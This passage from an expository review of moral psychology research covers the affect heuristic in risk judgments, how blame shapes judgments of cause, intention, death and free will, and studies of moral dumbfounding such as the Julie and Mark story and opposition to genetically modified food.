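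Skagerlund and colleagues also had one group rate only the risks and another group only the benefits. The correlation between the two sets of averages was −0.86, so the pattern does not depend on people answering both questions. They take this as support for the affect heuristic. But because different people rated the risks and the benefits, the correlation must come from something the two groups shared, which could be similar feelings about each activity or similar knowledge of it. The activities ranged from taking cocaine to drinking water and reading, and for those activities low risk and high benefit really do go together. Comparisons between people judging the same activity avoid this problem, as do experiments that change what people read.

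Studies have produced conflicting results about who shows the pattern most. The affect heuristic is supposed to be a shortcut, so people who think things through should use it less. In a second study by Skagerlund and colleagues, with 41 university students, those who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a short reasoning test showed a weaker inverse correlation. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, found nearly the opposite among 3,228 Swedes. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard saw harms and benefits as inversely related for all five technologies in the survey. Their correlation between the harms and benefits of vaccination to humans was −0.60, compared with +0.34 among those who disliked thinking hard.

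The positive correlation may partly reflect how this second group filled in the survey. Their average ratings of harm and benefit to humans were all close to 7 on an 11-point scale, whatever the technology. If some people tick high numbers throughout and others tick low ones, harm and benefit will appear to rise together even if nobody has thought about either. That would not explain why the keener thinkers showed such a strong inverse relationship. This relationship could arise without a quick feeling if they knew more about vaccines, which have large benefits and small risks, or if they were better at building a one-sided case, as Kahan would expect.

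### Examples that come to mind

People may also judge a risk by how many cases they can think of, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared this with the affect heuristic. They asked 33 students in Basel to judge, for every pair of 24 types of cancer, which kills more people in Switzerland each year. The students also reported how many people in their own circle had died of each type, and rated each type on features associated with dread. Among pairs where each measure favored one of the two cancers, the number of remembered deaths predicted 74% of the students' choices and dread predicted 54%, only slightly better than chance.

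Feelings mattered more when the question was about a single life. When the students were asked how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer, dread and memory predicted their answers about equally well. In a second study with 85 students and 41 causes of death, from lightning to heart disease, memory again predicted which cause students thought killed more people better than dread did, but only by about five percentage points. Many students seemed to use both, either combining them or relying on dread when they could recall the same number of deaths from each cause.

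Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change what people remembered and felt, which Pachur and colleagues had not done. In this experiment, 143 Americans tried to recall either two or eight people they knew of who had died from a given cause, sometimes with an upsetting picture on the screen. Those asked for eight gave higher estimates of the yearly death toll, with a median of 30,000 compared with 25,000 for those asked for two. The pictures made no reliable difference.

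This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because the pictures lowered people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale. It is also unclear whether memory caused the higher estimates. In more than 60% of cases people could recall no deaths, and being asked to recall eight may have suggested that such deaths are common.

Both studies were also about risk alone. Availability can explain why people overestimate a danger, but it does not directly explain why reading about a technology's safety would make it seem more useful. It could do so indirectly, if people who feel better about nuclear power more easily think of good things about it. Finucane and colleagues raise the possibility that the two shortcuts work together in this way. Few people know anyone who has been executed, so personal memories are of little use in answering questions about the death penalty, and feelings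 may influence the answers more.

### A feeling is neither a moral judgment nor a wish

In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic and colleagues describe affect as a "faint whisper of emotion", not the strong emotion the word can suggest. Affect also differs from moral judgment. Someone can dislike the thought of food preservatives without thinking it wrong to use them, and can judge a minor tax fraud wrong without feeling much about it.

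But the two often occur together. Among the 64 activities that Skagerlund and colleagues asked students to rate, shoplifting received the lowest benefit rating, below even cocaine and cigarettes. The students also rated it as riskier than skydiving. Shoplifters do get goods for free, so the low benefit rating looks like an effect of disapproval. But the students may have been thinking of the benefit to everyone, or of the risk of a criminal record.

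A feeling is also different from a wish to reach a certain conclusion, and the two can bias a belief in opposite directions. A nervous passenger wants to believe that the plane is safe, so motivated cognition would make the passenger too optimistic. Under the affect heuristic, the passenger's dread would instead make a crash seem more likely than it is. Similarly, an opponent of the death penalty presumably does not want courts to condemn innocent people. But if the thought of an execution feels terrible, that feeling alone could raise the opponent's estimate of how often courts do so, and lower the estimate of how many murders executions prevent.

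So a person can hold biased factual beliefs about a practice they condemn even with no stake in the answer. This may help explain why financial incentives had no effect in the experiment by Barron and colleagues, since money doesn't necessarily change how people feel about the subject. If a feeling causes the error, asking people to set their wishes aside may also do little good. Giving them more time and asking about one specific consequence at a time might work better, although the time-pressure experiment is only modest evidence for this.

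## How blame affects judgments of cause, intention and foresight

Blame depends on whether a person caused the harm, meant to cause it, and could have foreseen it. People who already condemn the person may judge these facts differently, just as people who condemn a policy judge its costs and benefits differently.

On the traditional view, people settle the facts first and assign blame afterwards. According to Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, theories of blame hold that observers consider causality, controllability and foreseeability. In 1985, the psychologist Kelly Shaver proposed a detailed version in which people judge whether someone caused an outcome, then whether that person was responsible, and assign blame after rejecting the person's excuses. Shaver offered this as a standard for good judgment and did not claim that everyone follows it.

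There is good evidence that blame responds to what a person intended, foresaw and caused. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman about Jenny, a student welding metal in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether the partner got burned. All three affected how much people blamed her. But Cushman told participants outright what Jenny wanted and expected, so their blame had little chance to influence their view of the facts. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work these things out for themselves.

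### The speeding driver

*Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) tested whether blame affects judgments of cause. In the first of four studies, 174 psychology students read about John, who was driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car. Half read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also mentioned one other cause: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who had ignored a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

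John drove at the same speed in both versions, but 69 of 87 students (79%) named him as the primary cause when he was hiding cocaine, compared with 43 of 87 (49%) when he was hiding the present. Even when the other driver had ignored a stop sign, 17 of 29 students named John in the cocaine version, compared with 8 of 29 in the present version.

Choosing a primary cause is only partly a factual matter, though. Alicke repeats an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife may name the parsnips as the cause and his doctor the ulcer, and neither is mistaken. Similarly, a student who named John and a student who named the oil might have agreed about what happened. The students also rated how far John was a cause of the crash, from 0 to 10, which is closer to a measure of belief. These ratings differed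 much less, averaging 6.50 in the version with the cocaine and 5.70 in the version with the present.

In the second study, a man named Robert missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him equally. Students listed ways he could have arrived on time. They mentioned a police stop 57 times when Robert had been speeding, but at most 34 times when the police had mistaken his car for a stolen one. Blame may explain the difference, but students may also have found speeding more useful to mention because Robert could have chosen not to speed, whereas he had no control over a police error.

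The fourth study allows a comparison between blame and the ordinary logic of cause and effect. In this story, a man called Starn poisoned his business partner, either deliberately or by carelessly mistaking a jar of dye for broth. The autopsy varied in whether the partner would have died without the poison, and in whether the poison alone was enough to kill him. Alicke measured how much more of a cause Starn's act seemed than the average of three other factors, such as the partner's liver disease:

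| What changed in the story | Starn's act compared with other causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Partner would have lived without the poison, or would have died anyway | 4.98 or −0.95 | 5.93 |
| Poison alone was enough to kill, or was not | 4.33 or 0.15 | 4.18 |
| Starn poisoned him deliberately, or by accident | 2.75 or 1.94 | 0.81 |

The medical facts affected judgments of cause five to seven times as much as Starn's intention did. Blame therefore seems to shift these judgments only as far as the evidence allows, much as Kunda would expect.

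### Blame first, reasons afterwards

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built these findings into a theory. It treats blame as a judgment about three kinds of control: whether the person chose the action freely, whether the action caused the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the harm. According to the theory, people assess all three deliberately, as in the traditional view, but they also react immediately to the event and the people in it, with feelings much like those in the affect heuristic. Even irrelevant features, such as a person's race or reputation, can trigger these reactions.

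A bad first impression of someone makes people want to blame that person, and they then review the evidence in a way that favors blame. Alicke calls this blame validation, and it is a form of motivated cognition. People may accept weaker proof than usual, exaggerate how much control the person had, or look for further evidence against them. In a later chapter, *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) add that blame validation can overwhelm people's tendency to forgive.

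Alicke describes an experiment in which a homeowner who had drunk two beers and was in a bad mood shot a presumed intruder in an upstairs bedroom. The victim was either a violent criminal who had burgled other homes nearby or the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, there to collect clothes for a beach trip. People thought the beer and the bad mood played a larger part in the shooting when the victim was the boyfriend.

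Guglielmo reports that in other studies using this kind of story, people thought the homeowner more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend. Calling someone negligent partly means that they should have foreseen the danger, and the victim's identity did not change what the homeowner could see when he fired. Guglielmo argues that the change in judgment may still be reasonable, because a father might be expected to know that his daughter's boyfriend could be in the house but has no such reason to expect a particular burglar.

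Guglielmo also used these studies to test whether people assign blame before they judge negligence. If they do, a worse outcome should increase blame even among people who agree about how negligent the homeowner was. This direct effect was reliable in only one of four studies, with an average correlation of 0.17. The indirect effect, in which a worse outcome led people to see more negligence and therefore assign more blame, was reliable in all four and averaged 0.42. This counts against the idea that people cite negligence only to justify blame they have already assigned. But it doesn't explain why the victim's identity affected judgments of negligence. A quick feeling of horror could be the reason.

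Guglielmo helped develop a rival theory, so he is not a neutral critic. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes that people notice that something has violated a norm, then ask whether someone caused it and whether they did so intentionally. If it was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person could and should have prevented it. Each answer raises or lowers blame, and people revise their blame when they learn something new.

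On this theory, readers treat John's cocaine as evidence of how he drove. Guglielmo suggests that they take someone rushing home to hide drugs to be more reckless or impulsive than someone hiding a present. They might then imagine John braking late or watching the road less carefully, which would make him more of a cause. American courts allow a similar inference. They bar lawyers from using a defendant's past wrongs simply to show bad character, but may admit them as evidence of intent or knowledge. Researchers could test Guglielmo's explanation by telling readers that John was fully alert and braked at once. If the cocaine still made him seem more of a cause, a wish to blame him would be a more likely explanation.

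### The chairman and the environment

The best-known result concerns intention. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and starts the program, which harms the environment as predicted. In the other version, the program helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

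Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when 42 people read about a lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, only 30% said he had moved them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated the blame for the harm at 4.8 out of 6 on average and the praise for the help at 1.4.

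This pattern, now called the Knobe effect, has held up better than many findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 well-known studies with thousands of participants. Only about half of the original findings held, including the Knobe effect. Among 7,982 people, the average rating of intention on a seven-point scale was 5.34 for the harmful chairman and 2.17 for the helpful one, a larger effect than in the original study.

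*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports the most representative test so far, using a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population. In this sample, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. Which story people read predicted their answers far better than age, education, income or personality did. The gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points wider among managers. The result for managers is hard to explain by loyalty, since they might have been expected to excuse a fellow executive. But these group comparisons were exploratory, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

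The effect may not be universal. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), an Iranian study, gave 16 scenarios to 416 university students and did not find the usual gap in any scenario. Only 26 students read each scenario, but a gap as large as the German one would have been obvious even in groups that small. Differences in the scenarios, language or culture could explain the result.

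Moral judgments also seem to affect beliefs about foresight. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter (2010) used the chairman story to ask about knowledge instead of intention. People were more willing to say that the chairman knew the program would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. Guglielmo lists similar results for whether the chairman decided to bring about the outcome and whether he was in favor of it. The result for knowledge is the most surprising, because the chairman is told what the program will do in both versions.

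If the effect extends to public policy, opponents and supporters of the death penalty may disagree about whether states kill innocent people intentionally, even if both sides have accurate figures on how often it happens. Officials who run a system of executions know that courts make mistakes, but they do not aim to kill the innocent. Opponents might still call these deaths intentional, while supporters call them accidents.

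### Is intention a moral idea?

Knobe thinks that people who call the harm intentional are using the concept of intentional action correctly, because moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept. Knobe later explained these judgments by comparing the chairman's attitude with the attitude people expect. People expect a chairman to want to help the environment, so an indifferent chairman falls short, and the help does not seem intentional. They also expect a chairman to be reluctant to harm it. Indifference is more favorable to the harm than they expect, so the harm seems intentional.

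Others attribute the effect to what the story implies about the chairman's attitude. People expect others to object when something bad is about to happen, so the chairman's failure to object suggests that he is content for it to happen. Saying "I don't care" about a benefit suggests much less. In experiments that Guglielmo cites, people judged the two side effects equally intentional when the harmful chairman sounded less welcoming of the side effect and the helpful one sounded more welcoming.

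The available answers also affect the results. When people could choose other descriptions, they rarely said that the chairman had acted intentionally in either version. Instead, they said that he had knowingly brought about the side effect, equally often for harm and help. Some of the original gap may therefore arise because people had to answer yes or no to "intentionally", a word that describes the case poorly. If so, the people who said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may have had the same beliefs about his state of mind as everyone else.

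Some explanations apply only to intention. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) note one based on trade-offs, in which people may see environmental harm as something the chairman accepts in return for profit, whereas he gives up nothing when the environment benefits. This might explain judgments about the original story, but it does not obviously explain why a bad motive makes a driver seem more of a cause.

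A broader alternative is that people identify causes by noticing departures from what is normal, without wanting to blame anyone. Oxygen and a dropped match are both necessary for a house fire, but people name the match as the cause because oxygen is always there. Norms about how people should behave may work in the same way. If people can easily imagine John following the rules and the crash not happening, his rule-breaking stands out as the cause. John was speeding in both versions, but in one his reason for hurrying was also a violation.

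This account extends to other people in the same event. *Causal superseding* describes how one person's violation of a norm can change how much someone else seems to have caused the outcome. Alicke's driver, John, fits this pattern. His average rating as a cause was above 7 out of 10 when the other factor was oil or a branch, but 3.87 when another driver had ignored a stop sign. The same drop would be expected if a wish to blame shaped the ratings, because the other driver was a second person to blame.

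### Judging whether a patient is dead

Whether someone is alive seems a more purely factual question than whether they acted intentionally. The answer matters for organ transplants because the dead donor rule forbids surgeons from causing a donor's death by removing vital organs. Many donors are brain-dead patients whose hearts are still beating. In *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, Nair-Collins and Gerend (2015) tested whether people's moral view of a transplant affects whether they think such a donor is already dead.

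In their first experiment, 219 Americans read about John, another car accident victim. He is permanently unconscious and cannot breathe without a machine. In one version, he has signed a donor card, his family agrees, and a surgeon removes his heart, lungs and other organs. In the other, he has refused to donate on religious grounds, and a surgeon who hates the family's race and religion secretly takes the organs at night. The second experiment had 267 participants and a less extreme contrast. The patient was an unidentified homeless man, and the surgeon either had a court-appointed guardian's permission or ignored the guardian's refusal in order to earn a bonus.

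| Forced-choice answer | Acceptable removal | Wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| First patient was already dead | 69% | 34% |
| Surgeon caused first patient's death | 20% | 62% |
| Second patient was already dead | 54% | 35% |
| Surgeon caused second patient's death | 33% | 66% |

The two versions of each story gave the same description of the patient's medical condition, so the patient should be dead in both or in neither. Nair-Collins and Gerend suggest that some people believe the donor is dead because they find the organ removal acceptable, whereas the dead donor rule requires establishing death first. In both experiments, people who were less favorable to euthanasia in general were less likely to say the patient was already dead. But their beliefs about death could have influenced their views on euthanasia, since someone who thinks permanently unconscious patients are still alive has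 a reason to oppose ending their lives.

The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence, but it also has a weakness. Readers may know that hospitals are supposed to take vital organs only from dead donors, so when everyone involved follows the rules, they could reasonably infer that doctors have already declared the patient dead. They have no such assurance when a surgeon ignores a refusal and operates in secret. The researchers kept the words "dead" and "brain-dead" out of the description, so readers had to infer whether the patient was dead. Giving the same medical test results in both stories would reduce the problem.

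Nair-Collins and Gerend say their results cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from Knobe's view. The bioethicist Robert Veatch has argued that, in discussions of organ donation, "dead" has come to mean no longer having full moral standing. If readers used the word in that sense, they were expressing a moral view of the patient rather than making a mistake about biology.

### Free will and the wish to punish

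Blame may also change beliefs about people in general. In *Free to punish*, Clark, Luguri, Ditto, Knobe and colleagues (2014) argued that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. They found that participants attributed more free will to someone who had behaved badly than to someone who had not, and that thinking about wrongdoing strengthened participants' belief in free will generally. Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, reports that people rated immoral historical figures as having had more freedom of choice than moral ones.

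The effect on general belief is more revealing than the other because the information account has trouble explaining it. People may learn something about a criminal from the crime, but a single crime is hardly evidence about whether humans in general have free will. The effect on general belief is also less well established. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) attempted three replications and again found that people attribute more free will to immoral agents than to neutral ones, but did not reproduce the effect on general belief. Andrew Monroe, like Guglielmo, co-authored Malle's model.

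The reply *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) reports 14 new studies with 4,014 participants. Half of the studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plans in advance. The results supported the motivated account. Across all the available studies, wrongdoing had an average correlation of 0.25 with the free will people attributed to a particular person and 0.13 with their general belief in free will. Wrongdoing therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in general belief. The effect was also small when researchers mixed the free will questions with others, as Monroe and Ysidron had done. The reply describes the evidence as supportive but not decisive. Wrongdoing probably affects general belief in free will, but only slightly.

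### What the rival accounts predict

Each account explains differently why a bad act changes people's judgments of the facts, so each predicts that the change will disappear under different conditions.

| Account | Why a bad act changes the judgment | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated blame | People want grounds for blaming someone | The effect shrinks if people can blame without those grounds, or have no wish to blame |
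| Moral concepts | Words such as "intentional" are partly moral | The effect survives careful thought, because it is not an error |
| Norm violation | Departures from the normal stand out | Harmless or admirable violations have the same effect |
| Information | Bad acts reveal motives and carelessness | The effect shrinks once people know the relevant facts about the person |

Some results clearly favor norms over blame. Guglielmo describes a version of the chairman story in which the side effect either broke a Nazi law or complied with it. Far more people said the chairman intentionally broke the law (81%) than said he intentionally complied with it (30%), though presumably few readers wanted to blame him for defying the Nazis. People also think it more intentional to break a dress code than to follow it, and to make toys in unusual colors than in the usual ones. However, someone who goes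 against convention has probably thought about it, so the choice is also evidence of what they intended, and these cases do not separate the norm account from the information account.

Monroe and Ysidron apply the same idea to free will, proposing that people attribute more of it when an act departs from a norm, whether the act is good, bad or merely strange. *Motivated Free Will Belief* responds with eight studies in which participants rated the wrongdoing as no more unusual than the behavior it was compared with. Wrongdoing still increased the free will that people reported. If the ratings captured everything that makes an act seem abnormal, norm violation cannot be the whole explanation.

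A more direct test for a motive is to change what people need to believe in order to blame someone. *Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister, 2019) did this in one of seven studies of whether people think free will can exist in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Some participants read an argument that people could be morally responsible without free will. They became less inclined to say that free will was possible in such a world, which is what we would expect if they had been defending it mainly to keep blame possible. Norm violation does not easily explain this result, because the argument was about responsibility in general rather than anyone's behavior. However, the argument might have changed how participants understood the term "free will", which even philosophers find hard to define.

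The accounts are also compatible. A person could notice John because he broke a rule, infer from the cocaine that he was careless, and then interpret the evidence more harshly out of dislike for him. Only the last step is clearly a bias. Alicke's experiments show a modest combined effect on judgments of cause, but they do not show how much of it comes from the last step.

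## Why people find harm in acts described as harmless

In most of the stories about blame, someone is harmed, and people disagree about who caused or intended the harm. Psychologists have also studied acts that seem wrong but hurt nobody. Many people who condemn such an act say it does harm, even when the story they read rules out any harm. One possible explanation is reverse influence, in which judging the act wrong leads people to believe it is harmful.

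### Julie and Mark

In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex. Julie takes birth control pills and Mark uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, used this story in interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Students who condemned the siblings had to defend their view to an interviewer playing devil's advocate. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that no harm had been done. The share of students who said it was OK for the siblings to have sex rose only from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the rest ran out of arguments and said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral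 dumbfounding, the stubborn keeping of a moral judgment while puzzled at having no reasons for it.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes other tasks the students were given. They read a story about cannibalism, and the experimenter invited them to drink juice that had briefly held a sterilized cockroach and to sign an agreement to give up their souls after death. The researchers expected the students to react strongly to all of these tasks but explain their reactions poorly.

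Haidt proposes that students felt a flash of revulsion, judged the act wrong because of it, and only then looked for harms to justify the judgment. The main evidence is that students still condemned the act after their claims of harm were rebutted. His interpretation also fits other experiments in which people defended views they had never held. But the interviews can be explained in two other ways. Students may have doubted the story and condemned the siblings for the harm they expected. Or they may have perceived harm as soon as the act struck them as wrong, in which case their belief in the harm was sincere but came partly from their moral judgment.

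### Do readers believe that nobody gets hurt?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average). They were much more doubtful that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that nobody close to them would face bad consequences (20). Every student rated at least one of these assurances 40 or lower.

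The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, much as the original study had. The interviewer listed the siblings' precautions and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. Of the 21 students who condemned the siblings, 17 dropped at least one reason they had given earlier, and 15 said they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. None of them changed their verdict, so most were dumbfounded by the original study's standard.

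But all 21 then said they still could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Some had given up reasons that the interviewer's assurances did not affect. Ten students had said that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason, although a rule against incest can apply whether or not anyone gets hurt.

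These interviews seriously weaken the original evidence because they show that people can say they give up an argument while still believing it. The original researchers also had a strict standard for what counts as a reason. They treated "It's just wrong to do that!" as an unsupported declaration, and they called students dumbfounded for refusing the juice after hearing that it was safe. Royzman and colleagues reply that finding a drink revolting is a good enough reason not to drink it.

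Expecting harm does not fully explain the verdicts, however, because five of the seven students who did not condemn the siblings also expected bad consequences. The two groups differed more in their beliefs about the siblings' relationship. Nineteen of the 21 students who condemned the siblings could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed, compared with one of the seven who did not condemn them.

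In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked among 53 students for anyone who truly had no reason for condemning the siblings. They set aside students who doubted that the act was harmless, and students who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. Of the 14 who remained, only four had condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one of the four changed her judgment, another changed her mind about the principle, and a third explained that he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of the original 53.

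The students in this study judged the siblings four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, so those who condemned the siblings may have expected harm because of that earlier judgment. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that a belief in harm is still a reason, wherever it came from. This is a fair answer to the claim that people have no reasons. But a procedure that excludes everyone who believes in the harm also excludes people whose moral judgment may have produced that belief.

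Liu and Ditto asked whether executions are wrong even if they prevent violent crime. Respondents may doubt that premise, as Royzman's students doubted the assurances they were given. If so, some will answer while still assuming that executions don't prevent violent crime, which would make moral judgments and factual beliefs look more closely matched than they are.

### Condemning the risk

People can also accept that no harm occurred and still condemn the siblings for risking it, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested this with two stories. In one, Julie and Mark were first cousins instead of siblings, a change meant to make the judgments less one-sided. In the other, a woman named Jennifer cooked and ate a piece of human flesh. Among 238 Americans, those who thought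 harm had been more likely also thought the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer.

To test whether thinking about possible harms makes an act seem more wrong, Stanley and colleagues had some people read three ways the act could have caused harm but did not. Others read three neutral ways events could have gone differently. Thinking about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins' act and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer's.

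This is forward influence, although the effects are small. People who read nothing about possible harms already condemned Jennifer strongly, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether they had thought of the risks on their own. The list of harms may also have raised the ratings by making the act feel more unpleasant, rather than by giving people reasons to condemn it. The researchers did not measure feelings in this experiment.

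Stanley and colleagues measured both disgust and perceived risk in two earlier surveys, and in five of the six stories, wrongness was more closely related to disgust. In the story about the cousins, wrongness correlated 0.80 with disgust and 0.61 with perceived risk. These results may support Haidt less than they appear to, because the surveys asked people how disgusted they felt, and in everyday English "disgusted" can simply mean strongly disapproving. If people used the word that way, the surveys measured disapproval twice, and the correlation tells us little about what causes it. The wording may also explain why the results seem to conflict with the third study by Royzman and colleagues, in which disgust no longer reliably predicted condemnation once they took account of beliefs about the siblings' relationship. That study asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite.

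### Is dumbfounding real?

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and colleagues have defended a more modest version of dumbfounding. They present people with counterarguments on a computer and then offer three answers: "there is nothing wrong with the act", "it is wrong and I can give a reason", or "it is wrong but I can't think of a reason". In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found that 16% to 20% of people chose the last answer. Including people who merely declared the act wrong raised the rate to between 24% and 32%.

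McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that Royzman's procedure excludes too many people, because someone can agree with a reason without having relied on it. They give the example of a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he readily agrees, but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. They therefore had 502 people explain their judgment in their own words, and asked them whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, to see whether those who objected to harm did so consistently.

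| Who the researchers excluded | People left | "Wrong, but I can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or moral norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who had also given that reason in their own words | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but a harm-based reason counted only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 (20%) |

The strongest support for the objection comes from the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did. More than half of them (66) agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it, so that reason clearly did not decide their judgment. The test of consistency is less convincing, because a person can accept the risk of a broken nose in boxing and still object to the risk of damaging a family. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

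McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found dumbfounded answers outside the West as well. About half of their Indian participants, and half of the Chinese participants who read all four stories, said at least once that an act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. The Indian results also cast doubt on the measure. People gave this answer more often about pushing a man to his death to stop a trolley (26%) than about sex between siblings (18%). The harm to the man is obvious, so people who say they have no reason may still be aware of a harm. They may mean that they can't answer the counterarguments.

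McHugh and colleagues attribute dumbfounding to habit. People learn to classify certain acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them that way, and they rarely discuss the reasons when the subject is taboo. In January 2016, for example, a Scottish petitions committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. On this account, a person may have no reasons ready for a judgment even if it didn't come from revulsion or a conclusion about harm.

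McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that people can become less likely to give reasons for a moral judgment when something else occupies their minds. This could mean that people construct their reasons after the judgment, but someone who already had a reason might also need to concentrate to put it into words.

### Seeing a victim in every wrong

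Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued in 2014 that people quickly and automatically perceive harm in supposedly harmless wrongs. In their theory of dyadic morality, people understand wrongdoing through a mental template of someone who does harm and someone who suffers it, so when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, they perceive one anyway.

Five studies tested whether people see harm in acts described as harmless, such as covering a Bible with feces or becoming aroused by watching animals mate. People tended to see victims in these acts, the acts brought ideas of harm to mind, and people who had just thought about them perceived more suffering. In the first study, people were more inclined to see victims when they had to answer quickly. If they had worked out the harms afterwards by looking for arguments, hurrying should have made them less inclined to see victims.

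According to the theory, seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, seeing it as wrong makes harm easier to perceive, and the additional harm makes the act seem worse still. This resembles the coherence model, with a strong positive link between "this is wrong" and "someone suffers", but it makes a more specific prediction because it explains why people add a victim rather than some other convenient fact.

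The time-pressure result is evidence against slow, deliberate rationalization, but not against a quick feeling that makes harm seem likely, as in the affect heuristic. It also doesn't show whether the dyadic theory or simple disbelief is the better explanation. Readers may doubt that the siblings will be fine because of what they know about families, and such knowledge can come to mind quickly. The dyadic theory and simple disbelief both predict the finding that people sincerely expect harm, so it supports both over Haidt's reading but doesn't favor either over the other.

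To separate the effect of moral judgments on beliefs about harm from the reverse effect, researchers would have to make an act seem more wrong without giving people any new reason to expect harm, and then see whether they expect more harm. Researchers attempted this with the essays on capital punishment. Experiments in which new information about harm leads people to condemn a behavior, like the one by Stanley and colleagues, test only the reverse effect.

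In *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) extend the dyadic theory to political disagreement, arguing that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, this challenges Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes that conservatives also rely on separate concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. In the death penalty debate, an opponent might think first of the prisoner as vulnerable, while a supporter might think first of the next murder victim. But how vulnerable someone is may be partly a factual question, so people's moral views could shape these assumptions as well as follow from them.

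There is also evidence that moral judgment involves more than harm. In four studies with American and Greek participants, psychologists measured perceived pain and suffering separately from perceived injustice, impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. Injustice was a better predictor than suffering of how wrong people judged an act to be, and impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. Researchers can define "harm" loosely enough to cover all of these, but then the claim that every wrong seems harmful is much less informative. Injustice is unlikely to explain why people condemn what Julie and Mark did, since both consented and enjoyed themselves. Impurity might explain it, or simply a belief that siblings should not have sex.

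### The dispute over genetically modified food

The same disagreement has arisen over genetically modified (GM) crops. Independent reviews had found no meaningful environmental risks from these crops beyond those of conventional farming. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey whose sample matched the US population in age, gender and income. Yet 64% of respondents opposed GM food, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Those who agreed, whom the researchers called absolutists, were more easily disgusted in general than other respondents and more disgusted by the thought of someone eating GM food.

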